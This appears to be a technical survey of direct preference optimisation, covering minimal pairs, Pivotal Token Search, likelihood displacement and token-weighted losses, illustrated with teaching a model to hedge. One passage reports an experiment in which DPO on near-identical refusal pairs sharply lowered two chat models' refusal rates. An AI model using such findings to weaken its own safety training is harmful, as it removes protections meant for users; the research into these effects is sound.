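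Here q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that a user turns the draft y into y′, and π* is the ideal model. Users must change worse text into better text more often than the reverse, in proportion to how much the ideal model prefers the better text. Misra and colleagues note that an edit may only partly improve the draft. Training the model to imitate the edit would then teach it the faults that remain in the text, whereas a comparison only requires the edit to be better than the draft.

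The paper also treats the amount of editing as a quantity for the model to minimise. This is a poor signal for a localised behaviour because changing a claim of certainty into a hedge takes a few words, while rewriting a greeting may take twenty, even if the user cares more about the hedge. DPO counts each edited draft as one preference, whatever the size of the edit. In tests with simulated users, a combination of methods outperformed any single type of feedback, but the tests measured success by the total amount of editing, which gives little weight to a short clause.

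### Correcting a passage or a step

*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses human corrections to train models not to describe things an image does not contain. Annotators correct only the mistaken passages in a description, and the training loss gives the corrected passages extra weight. Jiang and colleagues later used a language model to make the corrections, but their full method, which also changes the loss, ranked held-out pairs only slightly better than ordinary DPO.

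Correcting one passage works less well in mathematics, because later steps may no longer follow once an earlier one is changed. *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by treating the correct steps before the first error as part of the prompt and comparing a correct next step with the wrong one. Because the comparison ends there, no shared text after the difference can contribute to the margin. The two steps may still differ in wording and length, which could confound the comparison.

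*RLHF-V* and *Step-DPO* start by finding an error. Later work on Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, found that the decisive point in a solution is often a choice between two valid approaches. In one example, the model could solve an equation by cross-multiplying or by multiplying both sides by each denominator in turn. It was more likely to reach the right answer when it cross-multiplied, but a search for the first error would miss this choice because both methods are correct.

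### Pairs of single tokens

Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) describe a way to find such choices in the *Phi-4 Technical Report*. They call it Pivotal Token Search. A pivotal token is one that sharply changes the probability that the model will finish with a correct answer. The search works as follows:

1. Take a question whose answers a program can check, and keep it only if the model answers it correctly between 20% and 80% of the time. Pivotal tokens are rare in very easy and very hard questions.
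2. Generate a complete answer.
3. Estimate the probability of success at the start and end of a segment, beginning with the whole answer. To do this, sample many continuations from each point and count how many are correct.
4. If the two estimates differ by less than a set threshold, discard the segment. Otherwise split it in two and repeat the comparison on each part.
5. When a segment with a large change has shrunk to a single token, record that token as pivotal.
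6. Build a preference pair at that position. The prompt is the question plus all the text before the token. The chosen response is a single token that raises the probability of success, and the rejected response is a single token that lowers it. Both can come from continuations that the search has already sampled.

Splitting greatly reduces computation. To illustrate pivotal tokens, the Phi-4 researchers sampled 529 continuations after each token of one answer. Doing this for a 200-token answer would take about 106,000 continuations. If the answer has one pivotal token and only one half of each split shows a large change, the search needs estimates at about nine positions, or fewer than 5,000 continuations. However, the search can miss a rise and a fall in the probability of success that cancel within one segment. Abdin and colleagues note that it is certain to find every pivotal token only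 if this probability moves in nearly one direction throughout the answer.

Their illustration also shows why they avoided full-length pairs for this purpose. The model was solving a competition problem with an initial success rate of 31%. The word "negative", which had a probability of 0.31, made success much more likely. Later the model wrote "(a", which had a probability of 0.12 and made failure more likely again, but this answer still came out right. If the whole answer were used as a chosen response, DPO would raise the probability of both tokens. By the formula 2(1 − p), the gradient at the logits would be larger for the harmful token (1.76) than for the helpful one (1.38). Many other unlikely tokens that didn't affect success would add noise.

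Abdin and colleagues also argue that comparing next-token probabilities means little once two texts have diverged substantially, so the signal should come from the first tokens where they differ. A single-token pair is the extreme case, because both alternatives follow exactly the same text and there are no other tokens to produce a margin unrelated to the behaviour.

The search also provides the comparison that Zhang's definition of credit requires, which ordinary preference pairs lack. The label therefore reflects how much the token matters to this particular model.

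Microsoft trained Phi-4 on about 250,000 single-token pairs, then on about 850,000 full-length pairs labelled mainly by GPT-4o. It also tested each stage without the other.

| Benchmark | Before DPO | Single-token pairs only | Full-length pairs only | Both in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
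| Arena-Hard | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |

Single-token pairs produced essentially all of the improvement on MATH. Full-length pairs helped more on Arena-Hard, where a GPT-4 model judges the answers. The two sets of pairs also differed in size, prompts and label source, so the difference in results can't be attributed to pair length alone. The results still show that training on one token at a time can improve complete answers.

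A more recent experiment supports the concern about full-length pairs. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on pairs of complete mathematical solutions, all written by a smaller Nemotron model. They compared four datasets, which covered every combination of correct and incorrect solutions as the chosen and rejected response. Before this training, the model scored about 71.1% on mathematics. All four datasets raised the score, including the one that preferred incorrect solutions to correct ones. The resulting scores ranged from 71.9% to 73.0%, and the highest came from preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones.

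Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the learning signal comes from the quality of the reasoning. This doesn't easily explain the results from the reversed pairs, because a wrong solution from the same model would usually contain worse reasoning too. Some other effect of DPO training may account for part of the improvement. The correctness of the final answer had little effect on what the model learned from full-length pairs, even when correctness determined every label.

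A developer could adapt Pivotal Token Search to hedging by checking for a hedge instead of a correct answer. With the more plausible probabilities in the running example, the chance that the answer contains the full hedge is 1.2% just before "though" and 59% just after it. The search would easily detect this jump, but it would have to start from a hedged answer, which the model writes only about once in 85 attempts. The developer would also have to drop the 20% to 80% filter. The check would have to determine whether doubt is justified, which is much harder than recognising a hedge or comparing a number with an answer key.

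### Four meanings of contrast

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, appears to recommend the opposite of a minimal pair, describing high contrast between the two responses as critical. To train the reasoning models, the developers took chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. Training their own model further to imitate the 32B model's responses had made it worse, but the same responses became useful when paired with much worse ones.

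The approach comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which proposes that the difference in quality between two responses matters more than the quality of either. Across 21 datasets, performance after training rose with the average gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on the paper's scale, then levelled off. But some datasets with a positive gap produced no improvement, and the paper leaves open what else a gap needs to be useful. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in reasoning models. Training their model to imitate solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model made it worse, but training it to prefer those solutions to ones from a 3-billion-parameter model improved it.

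Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) reach a different conclusion in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. They used a reward model to sort responses by quality, then varied the chosen response's score and the gap between it and the rejected response's score. Better chosen responses with a similar gap raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. A wider gap with roughly similar chosen responses raised it by 3.0 to 4.6 points. When the chosen responses were identical and only the rejected ones differed, a wider gap raised it by 0.8 to 1.4 points.

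Huang and Goyal (2025) combine quality and closeness in a single score. Their *DCRM*, which stands for distance-calibrated reward margin, divides the difference in quality by the total difference between the responses:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the difference in reward-model scores, $e_\Delta$ is the token edit distance between the responses, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. Across datasets, the correlation with improvement in AlpacaEval win rate was 0.59 for DCRM, 0.43 for the reward difference alone, and −0.51 for edit distance alone.

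| Source | What "contrast" or "gap" measures | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| D'Oosterlinck and colleagues | Few irrelevant differences within a pair | Revised answers make better chosen responses than new answers from the same stronger model |
| *Olmo 3* | Capability gap between the two models that write the responses | A much weaker source of rejected responses makes the chosen ones useful |
| Pan and colleagues | Gap in reward-model scores | The quality of the chosen response matters more |
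| Huang and Goyal | Quality gap relative to total difference | The ratio predicts improvement better than either part |

Most of the disagreement comes from these different definitions. A minimal pair can be high-contrast in *Olmo 3*'s sense, because its responses can differ greatly in the intended quality and very little in anything else. Two unrelated answers of similar quality differ little in the intended quality and a lot in other ways. Huang and Goyal tested a dataset of roughly this kind, in which Gemma-2-9B wrote every chosen response and Mistral-7B wrote every rejected one. It had the largest edit distance and the smallest reward difference of their datasets, and it produced the worst results overall.

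One real disagreement remains. Pan and colleagues argue that the chosen responses set a ceiling on what DPO can achieve, while *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports gains from responses no better than the model's own. Pan and colleagues prove that, if chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the model with the lowest DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

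In the illustration of the ceiling, β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, so the formula reproduces the distribution of chosen responses exactly. It does not do so at the usual values of β. Suppose 10% of chosen responses and 5% of rejected ones hedge, and the model initially hedges in one answer in 85. If hedging is independent of everything else in the response, the ideal model hedges in 2.5% of answers when β is 1 and in 95% when β is 0.1. The formula therefore allows DPO to make a model hedge far more often than the chosen responses do, although saturation would normally stop training well before that point.

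The starting models may explain why the experiments differ. Pan and colleagues began with a model that could still improve by imitating its best chosen responses. The developers of Olmo 3 began with one that could no longer learn from imitating Qwen3 32B, so it could learn only from the comparison between chosen and rejected responses. For hedging, this comparison also matters more than the general quality of the chosen response, because a model can't learn when to hedge from an excellent answer that has no hedge.

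A minimal pair for hedging would have a high DCRM even if the reward model scored the hedged response only slightly higher. Suppose the hedge adds 0.005 to the reward score. The two clauses are six token edits apart, and their log-probabilities differ by 2.7, using the earlier probabilities for "though" and "and". The pair's DCRM is then about eight times that of a pair with the average values Huang and Goyal report for Llama-2-7B's own responses, a reward difference of 0.028 and an edit distance of 427. But if the reward model scores the hedged response lower, the sign reverses, and choosing pairs by DCRM would train the model to sound certain.

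Closeness alone is a poor way to select pairs. When Huang and Goyal removed the reward difference from their formula and kept the closest pairs, the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 22.41% to 14.81%, barely above the untrained model's 12.57%. Two nearly identical answers may mean the same thing. A developer who wants a model to hedge therefore has to make sure that the hedge is the small remaining difference, usually by constructing the pair on purpose.

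Huang and Goyal also examined what models learn from pairs by asking GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences between chosen and rejected responses, and between a model's answers before and after training. The two sets of differences had similar distributions, so models mostly learned features in proportion to how prominent they were in the training pairs. A six-word hedge would be the only difference in a minimal pair, but it would seldom be among the three most prominent differences between two separately written answers.

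### What an edit leaves behind

Editing can introduce its own confound. In CLAIR, the rejected response is the model's own text and the chosen response is GPT-4-turbo's revision of it, so only chosen responses contain GPT-4-turbo's wording. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that the model initially assigned the revisions a lower probability than the originals. DPO can therefore reduce its loss by favouring GPT-4-turbo's phrasing, whether or not that phrasing improves the answer.

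This initial gap also makes the margin harder to interpret. If a revision begins 50 nats less likely than the original, a margin of 4 with β at 0.1 closes only 40 nats of that gap. The original remains more likely even though the pair has almost saturated. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that their trained models had positive margins but still gave the rejected responses the higher absolute likelihood.

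The developer can reduce the trace by having the same editor write both versions of the clause and leave the rest of the answer unchanged. Both versions then carry the editor's style, so that style can no longer predict the label. Alternatively, the developer can mix edits that add a justified hedge with edits that remove one, so that edited text is preferred about as often as it is rejected.

A small edit can also make an answer inconsistent. If the body says that the brake disc is definitely warped and needs replacing today, adding "though I am only fairly sure" contradicts it. Training on such pairs teaches the model to attach doubt to confident text. Removing the contradiction means changing the body too, so the two responses differ in more than the added phrase. This limits the method for any behaviour that affects the rest of the response, as real uncertainty often should.

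Minimal pairs teach little beyond the behaviour they isolate, so a developer will probably combine them with ordinary preference data, as Abdin and colleagues did for Phi-4. Their results suggest checking the behaviour again after the second stage. Single-token pairs raised the DROP score from 82.8 to 86.1, but the full-length pairs that followed lowered it to 75.5. They consider the DROP scoring misleading, so some of the fall may come from answer format. Even so, a later round of ordinary pairs can reverse what the earlier training achieved, and nothing in that round would preserve a hedge that doesn't make a response more likely to be preferred.

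## Why near-identical pairs can make the preferred response less likely

A minimal pair prevents DPO from meeting its objective through friendliness or length, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen response becomes more likely. The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, which also grows when both responses become less likely and the rejected one falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The average log-probability of the chosen responses falls during training even as the loss falls. This is the main objection to minimal pairs, because several researchers have argued that the displacement is worst when the two responses are alike.

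### One margin, two outcomes

At one position, the model begins either the hedge with "though" or the claim of certainty with "and". The table shows two ways training could reach a margin of 1 with β at 0.1.

| | Before training | Hedge becomes likelier | Both words become less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of "though" | −3.91 | −0.21 | −4.91 |
| Log-probability of "and" | −1.20 | −7.50 | −12.20 |
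| Probability of "though" | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.007 |
| Probability of all other words | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Margin | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.313 |

The loss is the same in the last two columns. In the last one, the model has stopped claiming certainty, but it also hedges less than it did before training. Whether this matters depends on which tokens gained the lost probability. If it went to a full stop, the answer now ends without mentioning confidence, whereas if it went to "but", the model may be hedging in another way.

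Displacement is a different problem from ranking the two responses wrongly. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that most of the preference-trained models they tested gave the chosen response the higher probability less than 60% of the time. Ranking errors are easier to fix in minimal pairs, because the two responses start close together in probability. In the example, "though" becomes more likely than "and" at a margin of only 0.27, but this is of little use if both words have become rare.

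### Shared words after the difference

Arka Pal and co-authors offered an early explanation in the 2024 paper that introduced DPO-Positive, a modified loss. They argued that when two responses differ by only a few edits, training can lower the probability of the words that both responses share after the difference.

The gradients at the logits show how this can happen. Suppose the chosen response opens with a hedge and the rejected one with a claim of certainty, and the word "disc" later has a probability of 0.6 in the chosen response and 0.5 in the rejected one. Assume also that any change to the logit of "disc" in one context carries over fully to the other. Raising the word's log-probability in the chosen response pushes its logit up by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and lowering it in the rejected response pushes it down by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The net push is −0.1, so "disc" becomes less likely in both. The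 net push is negative because the word is more likely in the chosen response, as one would expect if the developer has already fine-tuned the model on the chosen responses.

These small changes can add up. If each of the 194 shared words loses 0.02 nat of log-probability, the chosen response loses 3.9 nats, slightly more than "though" gains when its probability rises from 0.02 to 0.81. The whole response would then be less likely even though the model had learned to hedge. Putting the clause last avoids this problem too.

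Razin and colleagues agree that small edit distances led to displacement in Pal's controlled tests, but they found that edit distance predicted displacement poorly in ordinary data. They sorted UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance, took groups of 512 from different points in the ranking and trained models with DPO on each group. The chosen responses became more likely on average in almost every group. But ordinary datasets probably contain few pairs as close as deliberately constructed ones, so this is weak evidence that minimal pairs are safe.

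### Similar hidden representations

Razin and colleagues also showed that displacement can occur even when the two responses share no words. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, which it can answer in one token. After fine-tuning three models on the preferred answers, they trained each with DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

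| Model | Chosen and rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
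| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

The probability moved to other spellings of the chosen answer when the two answers had opposite meanings, but much of it moved to the opposite answer when they had similar meanings. The results were similar without the initial fine-tuning and with a different preference loss.

Their explanation comes from how a model computes its logits. The network turns the text so far into a hidden vector, a long list of numbers, and each token in the vocabulary has a vector of its own. A token's logit is the inner product of the two, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If only the hidden vector changes, the logit of any token v therefore changes in proportion to

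$$W_v \cdot (W_w - W_l)$$

where $W_w$ and $W_l$ are the vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens.

In a toy example, each word has a vector whose first entry stands for agreement and whose second stands for emphasis. "Yes" is (1, 0), "No" is (−1, 0) and "Never" is (−1.2, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector along (0.2, −1). Each unit of movement changes the logit of "Never" by −1.24, that of "No" by −0.2 and that of "Yes" by +0.2. The logit of "Yes" rises because "Never" disagrees more strongly than "No", so moving away from "Never" also means moving towards "Yes". Suppose "No" starts with a probability of 0.85, "Yes" and "Never" with 0.05 each, and the remaining 0.05 belongs to words whose logits do not change. After ten units, the logit margin between "No" and "Never" has grown by 10.4, but the probability of "No" has fallen to 0.22 and that of "Yes"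 has risen to 0.69.

For longer responses, the analysis also involves the hidden vectors at every position. Razin and colleagues condense this part into the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = S_w \cdot S_l - \|S_w\|^2$$

Here $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sums of the hidden vectors used to predict each token of the chosen and rejected responses, and $\|S_w\|$ is the length of $S_w$. A higher score predicts more displacement. When the researchers repeated the UltraFeedback test with groups chosen by CHES, the order of the groups by score exactly matched their order by displacement. Chosen responses became much less likely in the highest-scoring groups and more likely in the lowest-scoring ones.

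The score is less informative about minimal pairs. For two single tokens after the same text, $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the same vector, so CHES is always zero. It therefore can't distinguish "No" over "Never" from "Yes" over "No", or any other single-token pairs, such as those used for Phi-4. For longer responses, zero is the highest possible score when $S_w$ and $S_l$ have equal length, and a long minimal pair will come close to it. This high score isn't a reliable warning that the preferred response will become less likely, because CHES leaves out some of the terms in the full analysis. One of those terms pushes up the probability of "though" at the position where it competes with "and".

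Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They gave two chat models unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and sampled two responses per prompt from each model. They preferred refusals to answers that complied, and used a reward model to choose when both responses refused or both complied. Because the models already refused most requests, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. On the training prompts, DPO reduced the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8% and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

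This experiment is evidence that DPO can reverse the behaviour it is meant to teach, but it applies only partly to minimal pairs. Most of its pairs were not minimal pairs for refusal, because both responses refused. Their labels therefore carried no information about whether to refuse, and training made one refusal less likely to favour another. The equivalent for hedging would be a pair of answers that both hedge, in different words.

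In the analysis of several training pairs, a token loses probability when it appears as the rejected token after other prompts, and the effect grows with the similarity between the hidden vectors. Pairs in which the evidence is conclusive and the confident clause is preferred make "though" less likely. If the model's hidden vectors barely distinguish conclusive from inconclusive evidence, "though" will also become less likely in answers where doubt is justified.

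### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) explain that when training pushes a token down, it lowers that token's logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to its own current probability. The most likely of these other tokens therefore gains the most, and unlikely ones can lose probability even though training didn't push them down directly.

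Suppose the model would end the answer with a full stop 60% of the time, continue with "and" 30% of the time and continue with "though" 2% of the time, with the rest spread over many words. One large step against "and" (a step size of 1) produces these changes:

| Next token | Before | After pushing down "and" | After also pushing up "though" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
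| "and" | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| "though" | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.064 |

Making the claim of certainty less likely also makes the hedge less likely, and most of the probability moves to the full stop. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is most severe when the rejected token was already unlikely, which often happens when a person or another model wrote the rejected response.

The last column shows why squeezing is a weaker objection to minimal pairs. When DPO pushes "though" up and "and" down at the same position, the changes to all the other logits cancel, and "though" becomes more likely. Razin and colleagues proved that in this simplified setting, with the hidden vectors held fixed, the chosen token never becomes less likely. They conclude that squeezing alone can't account for displacement. In a later version of their paper, Ren and Sutherland consider their conclusions compatible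 with those of Razin and colleagues. Squeezing is more of a problem for separately written responses, because the upward and downward pushes follow different texts and don't cancel in this way.

Ren and Sutherland used such pairs in their experiments, training several Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 examples from UltraFeedback or from a dataset of human preferences collected by Anthropic. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probability of many other responses, including ChatGPT's rephrasings of the chosen and rejected ones. All the tracked responses became less likely during DPO. To find out where the probability had gone, they took the most likely token at each position of the chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

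Once a chosen response starts to become less likely, ordinary DPO seldom reverses the decline. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked individual chosen responses over four epochs. Of those that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% continued to become less likely in each of the next three.

### Repairs and their costs

DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025), in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, give the loss as

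$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(m - \lambda \max(0, -\Delta(y_w))\big)$$

where $\Delta(y_w)$ is the chosen response's log-ratio. They used it with λ at 2.5 to train a Polish language model. In the example where "though" loses 1 nat and the margin reaches 1, the penalty is 2.5 and the loss rises to 1.70, well above its starting value of 0.693. Training therefore no longer favours that outcome.

However, the penalty applies to the whole response, so the model can avoid it without learning to hedge. If the log-probability of "though" falls by 1 nat but that of each of the 194 shared words rises by about 0.005 nat, the response is about as likely as before. Whenever the penalty is active, it also pushes up the probability of every word in the chosen response, including the shared words whose gradients would otherwise cancel.

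**Adding an imitation term** trains the model directly on the chosen response, as ORPO does. In the refusal experiment, this prevented the fall in refusal rates. But the model again learns to copy tokens other than the hedge. With the more plausible probabilities in the running example, only 1.9% of the imitation term's summed gradient comes from the hedge, and the rest comes from text that a minimal pair was designed to remove from the update.

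How much harm this does depends on who wrote the shared text. If the model being trained wrote it, the gradient from imitating it averages roughly zero at the start of training, because the expected gradient of the log-probability over a model's own samples is zero. If another model wrote it, the imitation term teaches that model's style and may also teach worse answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues estimate that models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the winning responses in UltraFeedback. A developer could apply the imitation term to the clause alone, but this requires a way to weight tokens differently.

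An imitation term can also keep the chosen responses likely without preserving the model's other abilities. The training objective in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* included such a term, and the likelihood of the chosen responses held steady, but performance still fell on tasks outside the training target.

**Anchored preference optimisation (APO)**, the family of losses introduced by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, controls each response's log-ratio separately. Its APO-zero variant is

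$$\mathcal{L} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l)$$

where each r is β times the log-ratio of the chosen or rejected response. This helps with saturation. If the rejected response has lost 40 nats and the chosen one has not moved, DPO's shared factor has dropped from 0.5 to 0.018. Under APO-zero, the factor for the chosen response is still at its maximum of 0.25, so training continues to push that response up.

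But the first training step has the same direction as in DPO, because both factors start at 0.25, so APO-zero can counter displacement only after training has begun. The separate factors also keep the two responses' pushes on shared text from cancelling. In the case just described, the rejected response's factor is 0.018, so about 93% of the chosen response's push on identical words remains. APO-zero then behaves much like imitation of the chosen response. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also propose APO-down, which lowers the probability of both responses, for models that already write better answers than the chosen ones. The developer therefore needs to know how the chosen responses compare with the model's own answers before picking a loss.

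**Filtering by similarity** removes the pairs most likely to cause displacement. In the refusal experiment, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates more than adding an imitation term did. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that refusal rates fell. The filter mainly kept pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer, so some of the benefit may have come from better labels rather than less similar text. The filter also discards most of the dataset. If applied to minimal pairs for hedging, it could discard the pairs the developer deliberately constructed.

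Sampling both responses from the model addresses squeezing, because the rejected response is then less likely to have a low probability under the model. But the two responses can still be too similar. In the refusal experiment, the models' refusal rates collapsed even though they had written their own training responses, while training on responses from a varied set of other models caused no displacement. It is also hard to obtain a hedge by sampling if the model rarely produces one.

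Ren and Sutherland tried an alternative that needs fewer resources. They first fine-tuned the model to imitate both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones would no longer be improbable when DPO began. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons against a model trained the usual way before DPO, and 69% after four epochs of DPO. With Claude as the judge, its win rate rose from 47% to 60%. Using this method for hedging would mean first teaching the model to write phrases such as "and there is no doubt whatsoever", which DPO would then have to train it to avoid.

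Other methods weaken the push against rejected responses or strengthen the pull towards the reference model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO* uses a loss, SquaredPO, that strengthens this pull for any chosen response that has become less likely. Only 4.21% of the responses that became less likely in the first epoch continued to do so afterwards. But returning a hedge to its original probability of 0.02 doesn't teach the model to hedge. Weakening the push against rejected responses may also hurt generalisation, since *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that this push helps DPO generalise better than imitation.

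No modified loss has emerged as a clear replacement for DPO. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison of 20 variants in which none significantly outperformed ordinary DPO after correction for the number of comparisons.

### When displacement is harmless

Displacement does no harm if the probability moves to responses that are as good as the chosen one. Razin and colleagues call this benign, and they think it is common in general training because many useful models were trained with DPO. For hedging, "though I am only fairly sure" would become rarer while "but I can't be certain" became more common. A developer who tracked only the first wording would wrongly conclude that training had failed.

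Making the preferred response less likely does less harm when many other responses are acceptable. A model can express moderate confidence in dozens of ways, but a date in a summary usually has only one correct value. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about mathematics, where few responses are correct and several researchers have found that DPO lowers performance. Even when there are many good alternatives, the lost probability may not go to them. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, rephrasings of the chosen responses also became less likely, and their probability fell faster than that of the originals.

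A fall in the chosen responses' average log-probability may also follow from the way the model was prepared. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an argument that DPO inevitably lowers it. The argument rests on an identity for the average log-ratio over the reference model's own responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0$$

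Any change to the model makes this average negative. If the developer has already fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen responses, those responses will resemble its typical output, so their average log-probability should fall as well. It may not fall if the chosen responses are unusual for the reference model. In the running example, a hedged answer is unusual for the model, so its probability can rise a lot.

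Researchers also use "displacement" to mean different things. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, reports displacement in a DPO run where the chosen responses' implicit reward rose and then fell back to about +2, while the rejected responses' reward dropped to −25. The chosen responses were still more likely than under the reference model, so this run showed no displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition.

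## Giving each token its own weight or target

Training on minimal pairs controls what DPO learns by changing the data. A developer who can't rewrite the responses can instead change the loss so that some tokens count more than others. Researchers have proposed more than a dozen ways to do this since 2024, which differ mainly in where the weights come from. Other methods drop the preference label and use a second model to supply a target for every token.

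### The weighted margin

A token weight is a factor that multiplies the log-ratio of one token. With weights $w_t$ for the chosen response and $u_t$ for the rejected one, the margin becomes

$$m_w = \beta\left(\sum_t w_t\,\Delta_t(y_w) - \sum_t u_t\,\Delta_t(y_l)\right)$$

where $\Delta_t(y)$ is the log-ratio of token t in response y. The loss is still $-\log\sigma(m_w)$, and DPO is the case in which every weight equals 1.

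If the weights stay constant during a training step, each chosen token's gradient is scaled by $\beta\,\sigma(-m_w)\,w_t$. A weight of 2 on "though" doubles the gradient on that word. But all tokens in the pair share the factor $\sigma(-m_w)$, so their gradients still shrink together as $m_w$ grows.

TDPO, which Zeng and co-authors introduced in 2024, works token by token but doesn't weight tokens differently. At each position, it measures how far the model's next-token distribution has moved from the reference model's. It adds up these distances for each response and adjusts the margin by the difference between the two totals. Every log-ratio keeps a weight of 1, so TDPO cannot favour the hedge.

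The scale of the weights matters as much as their pattern. Many methods rescale them to average 1 within each response, which can cancel the benefit. The table shows how far the model has learned the hedge when the margin reaches 4. The figures are for the two independently written answers about the shuddering car, with β at 0.1, on the assumption that training moves each token's log-probability in proportion to its weight.

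| Weight of each behaviour token | Weight of each other token | Shift of each behaviour token | Probability of each wanted token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 nat | 0.022 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.29 nat | 0.027 |
| 33.3 | 0 | 0.1 nat | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.5 nats | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.3 nats | 0.56 |

In the third row, all the weight is on the behaviour tokens, yet the pair saturates as early as under ordinary DPO, because the large weight turns a small change in the hedge's log-probability into a large margin. Lowering the other tokens' weights and keeping the hedge's weight at 1 avoids this. Dividing β by 33 in the third row would have the same effect, so a developer who uses weights that average 1 needs to retune β.

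Two papers interpret a large weight differently. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the weighted loss from a penalty on drift from the reference model that is stricter at heavily weighted tokens. Zhao and colleagues use the same form of margin but describe a large weight as letting a token move further from the reference model. The algebra favours the first interpretation because the strength of the penalty multiplies the log-ratio in the solution for a single position. A large weight makes a token's probability change faster at first, but the pair's loss then saturates after a smaller change.

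Weighting also removes part of DPO's theoretical justification. The original derivation leaves a single unknown term, which cancels. With unequal weights, each position has its own unknown term, which depends on the text so far. Zhao and colleagues note that these terms generally don't cancel once the responses diverge, and they call their objective an approximation. Dutulescu and colleagues likewise describe theirs as a surrogate.

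The simplest way to set the weights is to use what the developer already knows about where the behaviour occurs. If a program can find phrases such as "I am only fairly sure" and "there is no doubt", it can give those tokens a weight of 1 and the rest a weight near 0. RLHF-V similarly gives more weight to the passages its annotators corrected. The same weights can restrict an imitation term to those phrases, so that the model doesn't also learn to copy the surrounding text. Estimated weights are useful when nobody has marked the behaviour. Weighting doesn't help if neither response in a pair contains the behaviour.

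### Weights from two contrasting models

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, compare the probabilities that two models give to each token. One model, $\pi^+$, leans towards good responses and the other, $\pi^-$, towards bad ones. The weight is

$$w_t = k\,e^{\mu d_t}, \qquad d_t = \log\frac{\pi^+_t}{\pi^-_t}$$

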